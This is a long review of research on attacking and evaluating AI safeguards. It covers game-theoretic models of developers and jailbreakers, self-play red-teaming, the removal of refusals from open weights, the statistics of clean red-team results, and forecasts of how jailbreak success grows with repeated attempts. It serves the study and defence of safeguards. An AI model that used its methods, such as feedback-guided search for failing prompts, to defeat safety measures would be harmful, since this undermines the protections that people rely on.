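Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask how much a developer must spend to make attacking pointless. The developer commits to a rate *m* at which it finds weaknesses before attackers do and a rate μ at which it repairs them after a break-in. The attacker sees both rates and decides how hard to search. Each unit of effort costs him *c* and adds *r* to the rate at which he finds weaknesses. He gains *v* for each unit of time that a weakness stays usable.

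They prove that the attacker's best response is to do nothing whenever *m*μ ≥ *vr*/*c*, because the first unit of effort brings in roughly *vr*/(*m*μ) and costs *c*, and further effort brings in less. The developer can reach the threshold by finding weaknesses sooner, repairing them faster, or both. With *v* = 4 and the other quantities equal to 1, the attacker searches and, half the time, gets in first. Doubling both *m* and μ stops him from searching.

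Deterrence may cost more than it saves. With the same numbers, suppose the developer loses 8 for each unit of time the attacker is inside, and that raising *m* by one unit costs 1.5 and raising μ by one unit costs 2. By Majumdar and Chavan's formulas, the cheapest full deterrence costs 3.43. If the developer instead spends about 1.4 and accepts that the attacker will succeed a third of the time, its total cost, including the remaining damage, is 3.03.

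The theorem is sound, but it assumes that the attacker can see the developer's budget and competes with the developer to find a single weakness. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration, and their simulations check the formulas but don't test whether real attackers behave this way. Real attackers also differ in *v*, so a budget that deters a casual attacker may not deter a government. If AI tools halve the cost of searching, the required *m*μ doubles.

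*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models whose weights anyone can download. The developer edits the weights before release, and the attacker then inspects them and chooses a way to remove the model's refusals. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, so its commitment is as firm as it could be. The attacker wants the model to stay capable, so the formula for his payoff subtracts a penalty for lost ability as well as the resources the attack uses. A developer could therefore win if removing the refusals ruined the model, even if they could still be removed.

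### Jailbreaking as a game of several turns

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a conversation as a Stackelberg game. In each round the defender commits to a reply, and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. If a jailbreak succeeds, the attacker scores 1 and the defender scores −1. Otherwise both score 0. A reply that looks safe can still be a mistake. For example, if the model declines a request but offers a related safety tip, the attacker may be able to use that tip to write a more successful follow-up.

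Han and Zhu define an equilibrium for the whole game but prove no theorem about it, and they acknowledge that nobody could compute it because there are too many possible prompts. They settle for a local condition, which requires that prompts similar to the current one rarely produce a jailbreak. To meet it, their defense simulates prompts that an attacker might try next, stores any that would work along with those that have already worked, and blocks new prompts that are very close in meaning to a stored one.

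Over 200 rounds on DeepSeek-V3, the defense reduced the average number of jailbreaks from 54.4 to 13.3 against a program that explores prompts by a method borrowed from robot navigation. Against an improved version that concentrates on promising lines of attack, it reduced the average only from 79.0 to 39.4. More rounds also helped the improved program, as the defense stopped 71 percent of its jailbreaks over 50 rounds but only 50 percent over 200. On Llama-3.1-70B, the defense stopped just a fifth of the improved program's jailbreaks over 100 rounds.

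Even the better program is probably not a best response, because Han and Zhu didn't design it around the blocking rule. An attacker who knew that the defense blocks close paraphrases could make larger changes between attempts.

### Self-play

In self-play, a developer trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, so each keeps adapting to the other. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both roles. It rewrites harmful and harmless requests as the attacker to provoke a mistake, then answers them as the defender, and a separate model judges the result.

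They prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe according to the judge. The judge gives a plain refusal a score of zero, so the defender can guarantee a score of zero by refusing everything, and its equilibrium score can't be lower. If any prompt led to an answer with a negative score, the attacker would use that prompt every time and push the defender's score below zero, contradicting that minimum.

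The main difficulty is that the proof assumes the attacker can choose any prompt and that training reaches equilibrium. Liu and colleagues admit that reaching it exactly is hard in practice, and they add other rewards and training data to keep the model useful. Even at equilibrium, the model could give a harmful answer that the judge wrongly scores as safe.

Their results are a clear improvement but fall far short of the theorem. On Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of PAIR, an attack that refines its prompt after each failure, fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, fell only from 76 to 66 percent. Both attacks targeted the finished model, which could no longer adapt to them. Self-play gives the developer a better defense to commit to, but the attacker still moves second after release.

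Self-play also produces more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86 percent of its attacks used one tactic. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent.

OpenAI has tried self-play on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Most of the training was on prompt injection. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack, so the researchers trained it against many defenders at once. The attacker learned to probe each model for its particular weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one model often failed on others.

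Wallace and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains by learning from its failures. With the same number of queries, an attacker that revised its prompt after each reply succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. Calculations that treat retries as independent may therefore underestimate a persistent attacker.

Wallace and colleagues prove nothing about equilibrium, so their evidence is entirely experimental. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red's attacks on it succeeded less than 4 percent of the time on average in prompt injection scenarios left out of the training. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9 percent of attempts at a difficult type of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1, an older model without this training. Its resistance to other unfamiliar attacks ranged from just over 50 percent to 89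 percent. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is "far from solved" and that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks over several turns.

The test that gave the 4 percent figure was adaptive, because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. It also left out the deployed model's other safeguards, which would make a real attack harder. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the defender had made the last move in training. An attacker with enough computing power could make the next move by training a new attack model against GPT-5.6 itself.

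## What a clean test result shows, and what it cannot

After enough rounds of testing and repair, a developer's testers may stop finding failures. If the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the developer cares about, the developer can use this clean result to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is never zero.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the failure rate and *n* the number of independent tests. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

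(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who read about an operation with no reported complications. By this rule, which the paper credits to Hanley, if none of 60 patients had a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5 percent.

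By the same rule, a safeguard that passes 100,000 tests could still fail on 3 requests in 100,000. If the service receives 10 million similar requests a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. The developer would need 30 million clean tests to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

The limit can also be wrong. If the true rate is 3 in 100,000, one test in 20 will still come out clean. A developer that tests 20 different versions, all with this failure rate, has a 64 percent chance of at least one clean result. If it reports only the clean version, it can't claim 95 percent confidence.

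The rule gives a deliberately pessimistic limit, so it is a mistake to treat it as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose there are ten equally common categories of harmful request, with 300 clean tests in each. The limit for each category is 1 percent, so the average of the ten limits is also 1 percent. But pooling all 3,000 clean tests gives a limit of 0.1 percent on the overall failure rate.

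The result also depends on the model's settings during the test. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, repeatedly sampled one model's answers to a single prompt at two temperatures (a higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely words more often). They saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A clean test at 0.7 would give little assurance about a service that lets users raise the temperature.

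### Laplace's rule

The rule of three doesn't give the probability of any particular failure rate. For that, one needs a prior, meaning a set of probabilities assigned before the test. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average of (1 − *p*)^*k* over that range is 1/(*k* + 1), so after *n* clean tests the probability that the next *m* also pass is

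(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

With *m* = 1 this is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the usual form of Laplace's rule. With *m* = *n* it is about one half, so after 100,000 clean tests the developer has roughly an even chance of another 100,000 passes in a row. The chance of getting through a day of 10 million similar requests without a failure is about 1 percent.

These figures are sensitive to the prior. Jeffreys's prior, another common choice for someone who claims to know nothing, gives more weight to failure rates near 0 and 1, which raises the chance of another *n* passes from 50 to about 71 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends putting all the available information into the prior. A developer usually has some, such as how often earlier versions of its safeguard failed. But if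 it needs to claim a very low failure rate, most of its confidence must come from the prior, because a test of feasible size adds so little.

### The precedent of aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem when they began using software to control aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived a version of Laplace's rule for running time. If software has run for some period without failing, someone with no other evidence should give it an even chance of running at least that long again before it fails. To claim a median of a billion hours to the next failure, that person would need to have seen the software run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

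They also calculated how strong a prior an engineer would need to avoid such a long test. To claim a median of a million hours after testing for only a thousand, the engineer must essentially have believed that figure before the test began.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

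Testing is feasible, at least in theory, for a system that people use rarely and testers can run quickly. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A popular chatbot is close to the opposite extreme, since it may receive more requests in a day than its developer tried in all of its testing.

Fixing failures as they appear has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one program's first six bugs and calculated that its programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

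A repair can introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini would want a long run without failures after every fix. Similarly, if one of 100,000 test prompts gets past a safeguard classifier and the developer retrains it, the other 99,999 results are evidence about the old version. Rerunning the same prompts is useful, but it gives weaker evidence than a fresh sample because the developer retrained the classifier to block one of them.

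A developer also cannot get around the limit by testing each layer of a safeguard separately and multiplying the failure rates, because the layers may fail on the same prompts. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They add that if such joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, someone could test for 100 years and probably never see one.

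In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stand by their earlier basic message but reject the fixed numerical limits others had attributed to them. How much a test can prove depends on how much testing someone can do, and faster computers have made huge simulated tests possible. With tests that large, the main doubt is whether the test equipment works and whether the answers are checked correctly.

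Language model tests depend heavily on the judge's accuracy, because testers often use another model as the judge. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers at random, 100,000 clean tests put an upper limit of about 6 in 100,000 on the true failure rate, instead of the 3 in 100,000 they would give with a judge that misses nothing. If the judge always misses a certain kind of harmful answer, no number of tests with that judge will reveal it.

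### How far a clean result should shift belief

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this older statistical work to safety tests of language models. It is a single-author preprint from the research arm of APIsec, a security company. Kaur claims no new mathematics. The main figures are correct, but two of the comparisons are misleading.

Kaur compares two hypotheses, a riskier one with failure rate *p* and a safer one with half that rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the riskier hypothesis divided by its probability under the safer one:

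[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]^*n*.

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterward. A ratio near 1 means the result provides almost no evidence either way.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on that many prompts is about 0.07 times as likely if the failure rate is 1 percent as it is if the rate is 0.5 percent. For someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely, this result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 7 percent. If the two rates are instead 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50 to 44 percent.

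The table gives Kaur's figures for three values of the riskier rate. The first two rows concern the chance that a safeguard with that rate still produces a clean result, which Kaur calls false certification.

| | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
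| Clean prompts needed to shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The last row would suit a regulator who initially thinks the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one.

Kaur uses these results to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. A safeguard that fails on 1 percent of harmful requests will almost certainly fail at least once in 520 prompts, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. This is a fair defense for common harms, as long as the prompts represent the requests in question. For rare harms, the required number of prompts quickly becomes impractical. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the feasible maximum. A clean result on that many can't halve the odds of the riskier hypothesis if the failure rate under that hypothesis is below about 1.4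 in 100,000. The developer would then need other evidence, possibly from methods that extrapolate beyond the sample.

Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1 percent of the time and one that fails 0.5 percent of the time. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23 percent. A developer could therefore have good evidence that its new safeguard rarely fails on such prompts without having good evidence that it fails less often than the old one.

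All the rates in these comparisons are assumptions. Few developers have published failure rates for their best models, and nobody has good figures for the rarest and most serious harms.

### One failure against a clean sheet

Kaur also compares the strength of a single failure and a clean result as evidence. In a test of *n* prompts, they are equally strong when the failure rate under the riskier hypothesis is about 0.69/*n*, or 0.133 percent for 520 prompts. Below that rate, the single failure is stronger evidence. At 0.01 percent, for instance, one failure nearly doubles the odds of the riskier hypothesis, while a clean result reduces them by less than 3 percent.

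According to Kaur, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure when the failure rate is above 0.133 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, it is stronger by a factor of 1.4, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The arithmetic is correct, but most readers would misread the comparison, because both results are reassuring at that rate and the clean one is only slightly more so. A safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one that fails half as often should fail two or three times, so a single failure also favors the safer hypothesis.

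A single failure favors the riskier hypothesis only if the riskier rate is below about 0.27 percent, so a clean result outweighs a failure that favors that hypothesis only when the rate is between 0.13 and 0.27 percent. Kaur notes that a failure stops favoring the riskier hypothesis above this range, but still cites the factor of 1.4 in favor of benchmarks.

Some failures matter however unlikely they are. A clean test result can't rule them out, though testers can show that a model is able to give a harmful answer by reproducing it.

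### Prompts that resemble one another

All these calculations assume independent tests. But people often write benchmark prompts from a few templates, or paraphrase one prompt many times, so a safeguard that blocks one version will probably block the others too. The tester then has less evidence than the same number of independent prompts would provide.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is how strongly results within a cluster agree, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With clusters of 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 0.6 percent to about 2 percent. If ρ were 1, the 520 prompts would be equivalent to only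 about 21. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final figure.

Sampling several answers to each prompt causes the same problem. For its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 test prompts, or 1,640 in all. Four prompts produced at least one answer worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of such test prompts that would produce a bad answer. Anthropic didn't report how many answers were bad, so readers can't calculate the share of bad answers, which is closer to what a user would experience.

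### Why a campaign counts as one trial

Kaur counts an adaptive attacker's whole campaign as one trial because each attempt depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a red-teamer sends 100 prompts, revises each in response to the last reply, and never gets through. The red-teamer may have started with a poor idea and used the other 99 prompts to refine it, so it would be wrong to count the prompts as 100 independent tests and put an upper limit of 3 percent on the attacker's success rate. To get a second trial, the developer has to start again with a different person, or at least a different random seed, and pass on nothing from the first.

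The rule of three is inaccurate with so few trials, but the exact formula still works. After one failed campaign, the upper limit on the chance that a similar campaign would succeed is 95 percent, and after five it is 45 percent.

A campaign can be much better evidence if the developer knows how often the same procedure succeeds against other models. Kaur imagines a procedure that breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to cut the odds as much in the comparison between rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent. To measure the 90 percent figure, the developer would have to run the procedure on models it knows are unsafe. Almost no developers report such a measurement.

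Attack success rate alone doesn't show how informative a procedure is. If a procedure broke 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, one failed campaign would reduce the odds that a model is unsafe by only a third. Kaur's table of examples compares five such campaigns with one campaign using the better procedure, and Kaur writes in the caption that the evidence differs by "two orders of magnitude". The figures in the table are 2.92 and 3.17 bits, which are nearly equal. Per campaign, the better procedure provides about five times as much evidence. The point about success rates still holds, but the difference is much smaller than the caption suggests.

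To let readers make these calculations for themselves, Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each category of harm. They include:

- the threat model and the attack procedure;
- what counts as one trial, how many there were and how many failed;
- how many answers the tester sampled per prompt, and how closely related results agreed;
- the upper limit on the failure rate, with and without a correction for clustering;
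- how often the procedure succeeds against models already known to be unsafe or acceptable;
- how the test prompts differ from those in real use;
- the strongest claim that the result supports.

Most entries require information that a developer should already have. In a preliminary review of nine published reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of failures and trials behind a harm rate.

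The template defines *m* as the number of answers per prompt, but its formula for the effective sample size comes from the discussion of clustering, where *m* is the number of related prompts. A developer that sampled one answer per prompt and followed the template would set *m* to 1 and make no correction, even if all its prompts were paraphrases of each other. The template should ask for both numbers.

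### The attacker chooses another distribution

A developer could fill in the template perfectly and still have no upper bound on how often a determined attacker will succeed. The rule of three and Kaur's likelihood ratios apply only to prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test. The safeguard may fail on prompts that the test almost never produces but that an attacker sends every time.

Kaur measured part of this gap by comparing two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. Benchmark prompts were at least three times as similar to one another as to the queries. As Kaur acknowledges, this shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. The benchmarks may be closer to real attacks, but nobody has published a large collection of those for comparison.

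Testers can sometimes apply a test result to real use by assuming, for example, that no prompt is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test. The real failure rate is then at most ten times the rate in the test, so a clean result on 100,000 prompts would give a limit of 3 in 10,000. This assumption may be reasonable for ordinary users, whose habits change slowly, but not for an attacker who has found one working prompt and sends nothing else, because that prompt may be billions of times as common in his traffic as in the test.

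With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible strings of 50 tokens. If one in a billion of these defeats the safeguard, then 10^241 strings work, yet a tester who tries 100,000 strings at random has a 99.99 percent chance of finding none of them.

An attacker with useful feedback can find such rare failures quickly. Suppose a prompt works only if it has 30 particular features, each of which appears independently in half of all test prompts. About one prompt in a billion has all 30, so a random search would need about a billion attempts on average. An attacker who sees a score that rises with each correct feature can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and succeed within 31 attempts. If he saw only success or failure, he could do little better than guess. Real attackers usually get feedback between these extremes, such as a partial answer or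 a softer refusal.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind studied programs that control a simulated human body and have to keep it standing. Starting from random postures, the typical program fell about once in 110,000 attempts. The researchers then used falls by earlier, less capable versions to train a predictor of which postures were dangerous. Before each attempt, they drew a batch of random postures and tried the one with the highest predicted risk. Tested this way, the typical program fell within 33 attempts.

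The search used only postures from the original distribution, so random testing could also have found the same failures, given enough time. The search depended on the earlier versions failing in similar ways. Jailbreakers have a comparable shortcut if an older or downloadable model shares their target's weaknesses.

In a simpler experiment at Google, described in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to tell which of two spheres in 500 dimensions a point lay on. One sphere had radius 1 and the other 1.3. The network classified 20 million random points without an error, so by the rule of three its error rate was at most 1.5 in 10 million. The researchers then moved random points along the sphere in whatever direction most increased the network's error, and found mistakes nearby. The average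 distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they located was 0.18, whereas no two of 10,000 random points were closer together than 1.25.

Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network whose errors they could identify from its coefficients. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors anywhere on either sphere. After training on only a million, it again passed 20 million random tests, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were wrong. They estimated its error rate at about 10^−20, so finding the first error at 10 million random tests a day would take about 27 billion years. Random testing could not distinguish this network from the perfect one. The researchers could do so only because the network was simple enough to analyze completely, and formal proofs about language models are much harder to obtain.

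A tester could instead sample attackers. If 300 independent teams each ran a full campaign and none succeeded, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 1 percent on the success rate of similar teams, at 95 percent confidence. The test would be very expensive, and the bound would apply only to teams with the same skills, tools and budget. Next year's attackers may have better tools. Even if they don't, a 1 percent success rate would mean about ten successes among the next thousand teams, and one team that finds a universal jailbreak can share it with everyone else.

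## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

By the rule of three, a developer needs 3 million tests without a failure to put an upper limit of one in a million on a failure rate. Some researchers try to use far fewer tests by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure, not only whether it did. This is possible because language models sample each word at random according to calculated probabilities, so anyone who can see those probabilities can calculate how likely a harmful answer was, even if the model refused.

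### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the query produces a given behavior. A model may refuse two queries in a test even though their elicitation probabilities are one in 100 and one in a billion. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise predictably as the set grows, so a developer can measure it on a small set and forecast it for a much larger one.

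The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is, and extends the line to rarer queries.

The straight line means −ln *p* shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter, the elicitation probability will be about 0.6 percent for the worst of 10,000 queries, 2 percent for the worst of 100,000, and 5 percent for the worst of a million.

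The line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends toward one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and justify the choice mainly by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training. The case for the method therefore depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

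The researchers tested the forecasting method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers calculated how likely several Claude models were to respond with a particular sentence containing a key fact. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

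The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is larger than you would expect from those figures. If the 72 percent figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores and not just the highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence.

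The probability of one fixed sentence is quick to calculate, but it doesn't count other wordings that give the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked whether a key word appeared anywhere in them. Their predictions of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75 percent of the time.

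Risk also accumulates across queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 50,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one will, even though no single query is much of a threat. Jones and colleagues also used a test of 1,000 queries to forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

### Making rare outputs common

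Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, had already studied a narrower version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often small language models would choose a particular next token when given random inputs from a precisely defined distribution, such as strings of common English words. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling with that budget would usually not produce the token even once. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

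One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different source that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Each input *x* that produces the output counts as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) of a success, where *P*(*x*) is the input's probability under the original source and *Q*(*x*) is its probability under the new one. Suppose the new source makes each such input 10,000 times as likely, and one in 10,000 of the inputs drawn from it produces the output. Each success then counts as 1/10,000, so the estimate for the original source is one in 100 million.

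The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a single input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the model's internal activations on each input into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, treating the two as independent, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the output.

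Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton still wanted better versions of activation extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behavior. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting one is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

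The models had at most four layers, and each "behavior" was a single token, which a developer could block. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers the same range of probabilities and criticizes activation extrapolation for assuming that the two parts of the activations are independent. They are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, so the estimate can be biased.

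Other researchers have since worked on estimating the probability of harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method for this, intended to guide decisions about deployment. Nazeri and colleagues search the possible continuations of a prompt, starting with those most likely to turn harmful, judging by the model's internal states. From this they calculate a proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt. A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but showing that it is safe requires an upper bound.

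### Success over many attempts

In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported that the success rate of a jailbreak rises in a regular way with the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed their data and give the relation as

−ln(success rate) ≈ *a* × *N*^−*b*,

where *N* is the number of attempts at each request, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the type of input. Take an invented attack with *a* = 4.6 and *b* = 0.3, so that its success rate is exp(−4.6 × *N*^−0.3).

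| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests on which the attack works | 1% | 10% | 31% | 56% | 75% |

A developer that tries each request once would report a success rate of 1 percent, although an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts gets answers to three quarters of the requests. The test doesn't show how quickly the success rate will rise with more attempts. If *b* were 0.1, the attack would work 1 percent of the time on the first attempt, but 10,000 attempts would succeed on only 16 percent of requests. The developer also can't assume that every attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success. That assumption would give a success rate of 63 percent after 100 attempts and virtually 100 percent after 10,000.

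Success rises more slowly than that because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of all requests have a 10 percent chance of success per attempt and the other half have a chance of one in 10,000. After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all of the first half but only about 1 percent of the second, and further progress is slow. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that on any single request, the chance of repeated failure falls exponentially, as expected for independent attempts. They proved that the average across requests follows a power law only if there are enough very hard requests, distributed in the right way. They also explained that success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law in Hughes's data because the attacks succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average.

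The requests that never succeed in a small test therefore matter most to a forecast. If a request fails 100 times out of 100, a naive forecast predicts that it will never succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, to the results for all requests together. This allows for requests with success rates too low to show up in the test. The method used 100 attempts at each of 159 requests to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Across three attacks on two models, its average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the naive forecast.

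Feng and colleagues can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. For three combinations of attack and model, they predicted that reaching a 95 percent success rate would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223. They also found that ranking attacks by their success on one attempt can give the wrong order. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another at first but overtook it by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts its success rate was 93 percent, compared with 75 percent for the other.

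An earlier paper proposed a similar fit. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why it is risky to fit a line to the early part of the curve and extend it. The points come from the same samples, so they share errors, and the trend over the first few attempts may not hold later. They recommend using more of the test's attempts on the hardest requests.

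Even the beta distribution may not hold over longer ranges of attempts. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two small open models and found that the exponent kept rising, so a power law fitted to early attempts will overestimate how many requests remain unbroken. Fitted to the first 100 attempts, Biroli's model predicted the share still unbroken to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by up to a factor of 2, and a fixed power law by up to a factor of 20. These are one researcher's tests of his own model, mostly with an attack that needs white-box access, so they are better evidence against the fixed power law than for Biroli's model.

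The end of the curve can also be misleading. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a change from a power law to exponential growth. Biroli attributes such changes to small sets of requests. Once attacks have succeeded on nearly every request, the curve reflects only the hardest one left, and a larger set would have contained harder ones.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, then 100 attempts at a request that the model always refuses will produce at least one false success 63 percent of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that resending requests unchanged appeared to succeed on 100 percent of them when a program checked only for words of refusal, and on 50 percent when a language model judged the answers. A human audit of Biroli's data found that 14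 percent of the answers flagged by one of his two judges were harmful, compared with 79 percent for the other.

### What a new attack changes

All these forecasts assume that future prompts will come from the distribution the developer sampled. (Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, but then corrects back to the original.) Extreme-value forecasts also assume that the tail keeps its shape beyond the sample. Suppose one query in a million contains a trick that works every time. A test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, so the ten highest scores will show no sign of it. The developer in the earlier example would forecast an elicitation probability of 5 percent for the worst of a million queries, even though there is a 63 percent chance that the million include at least one query that always works.

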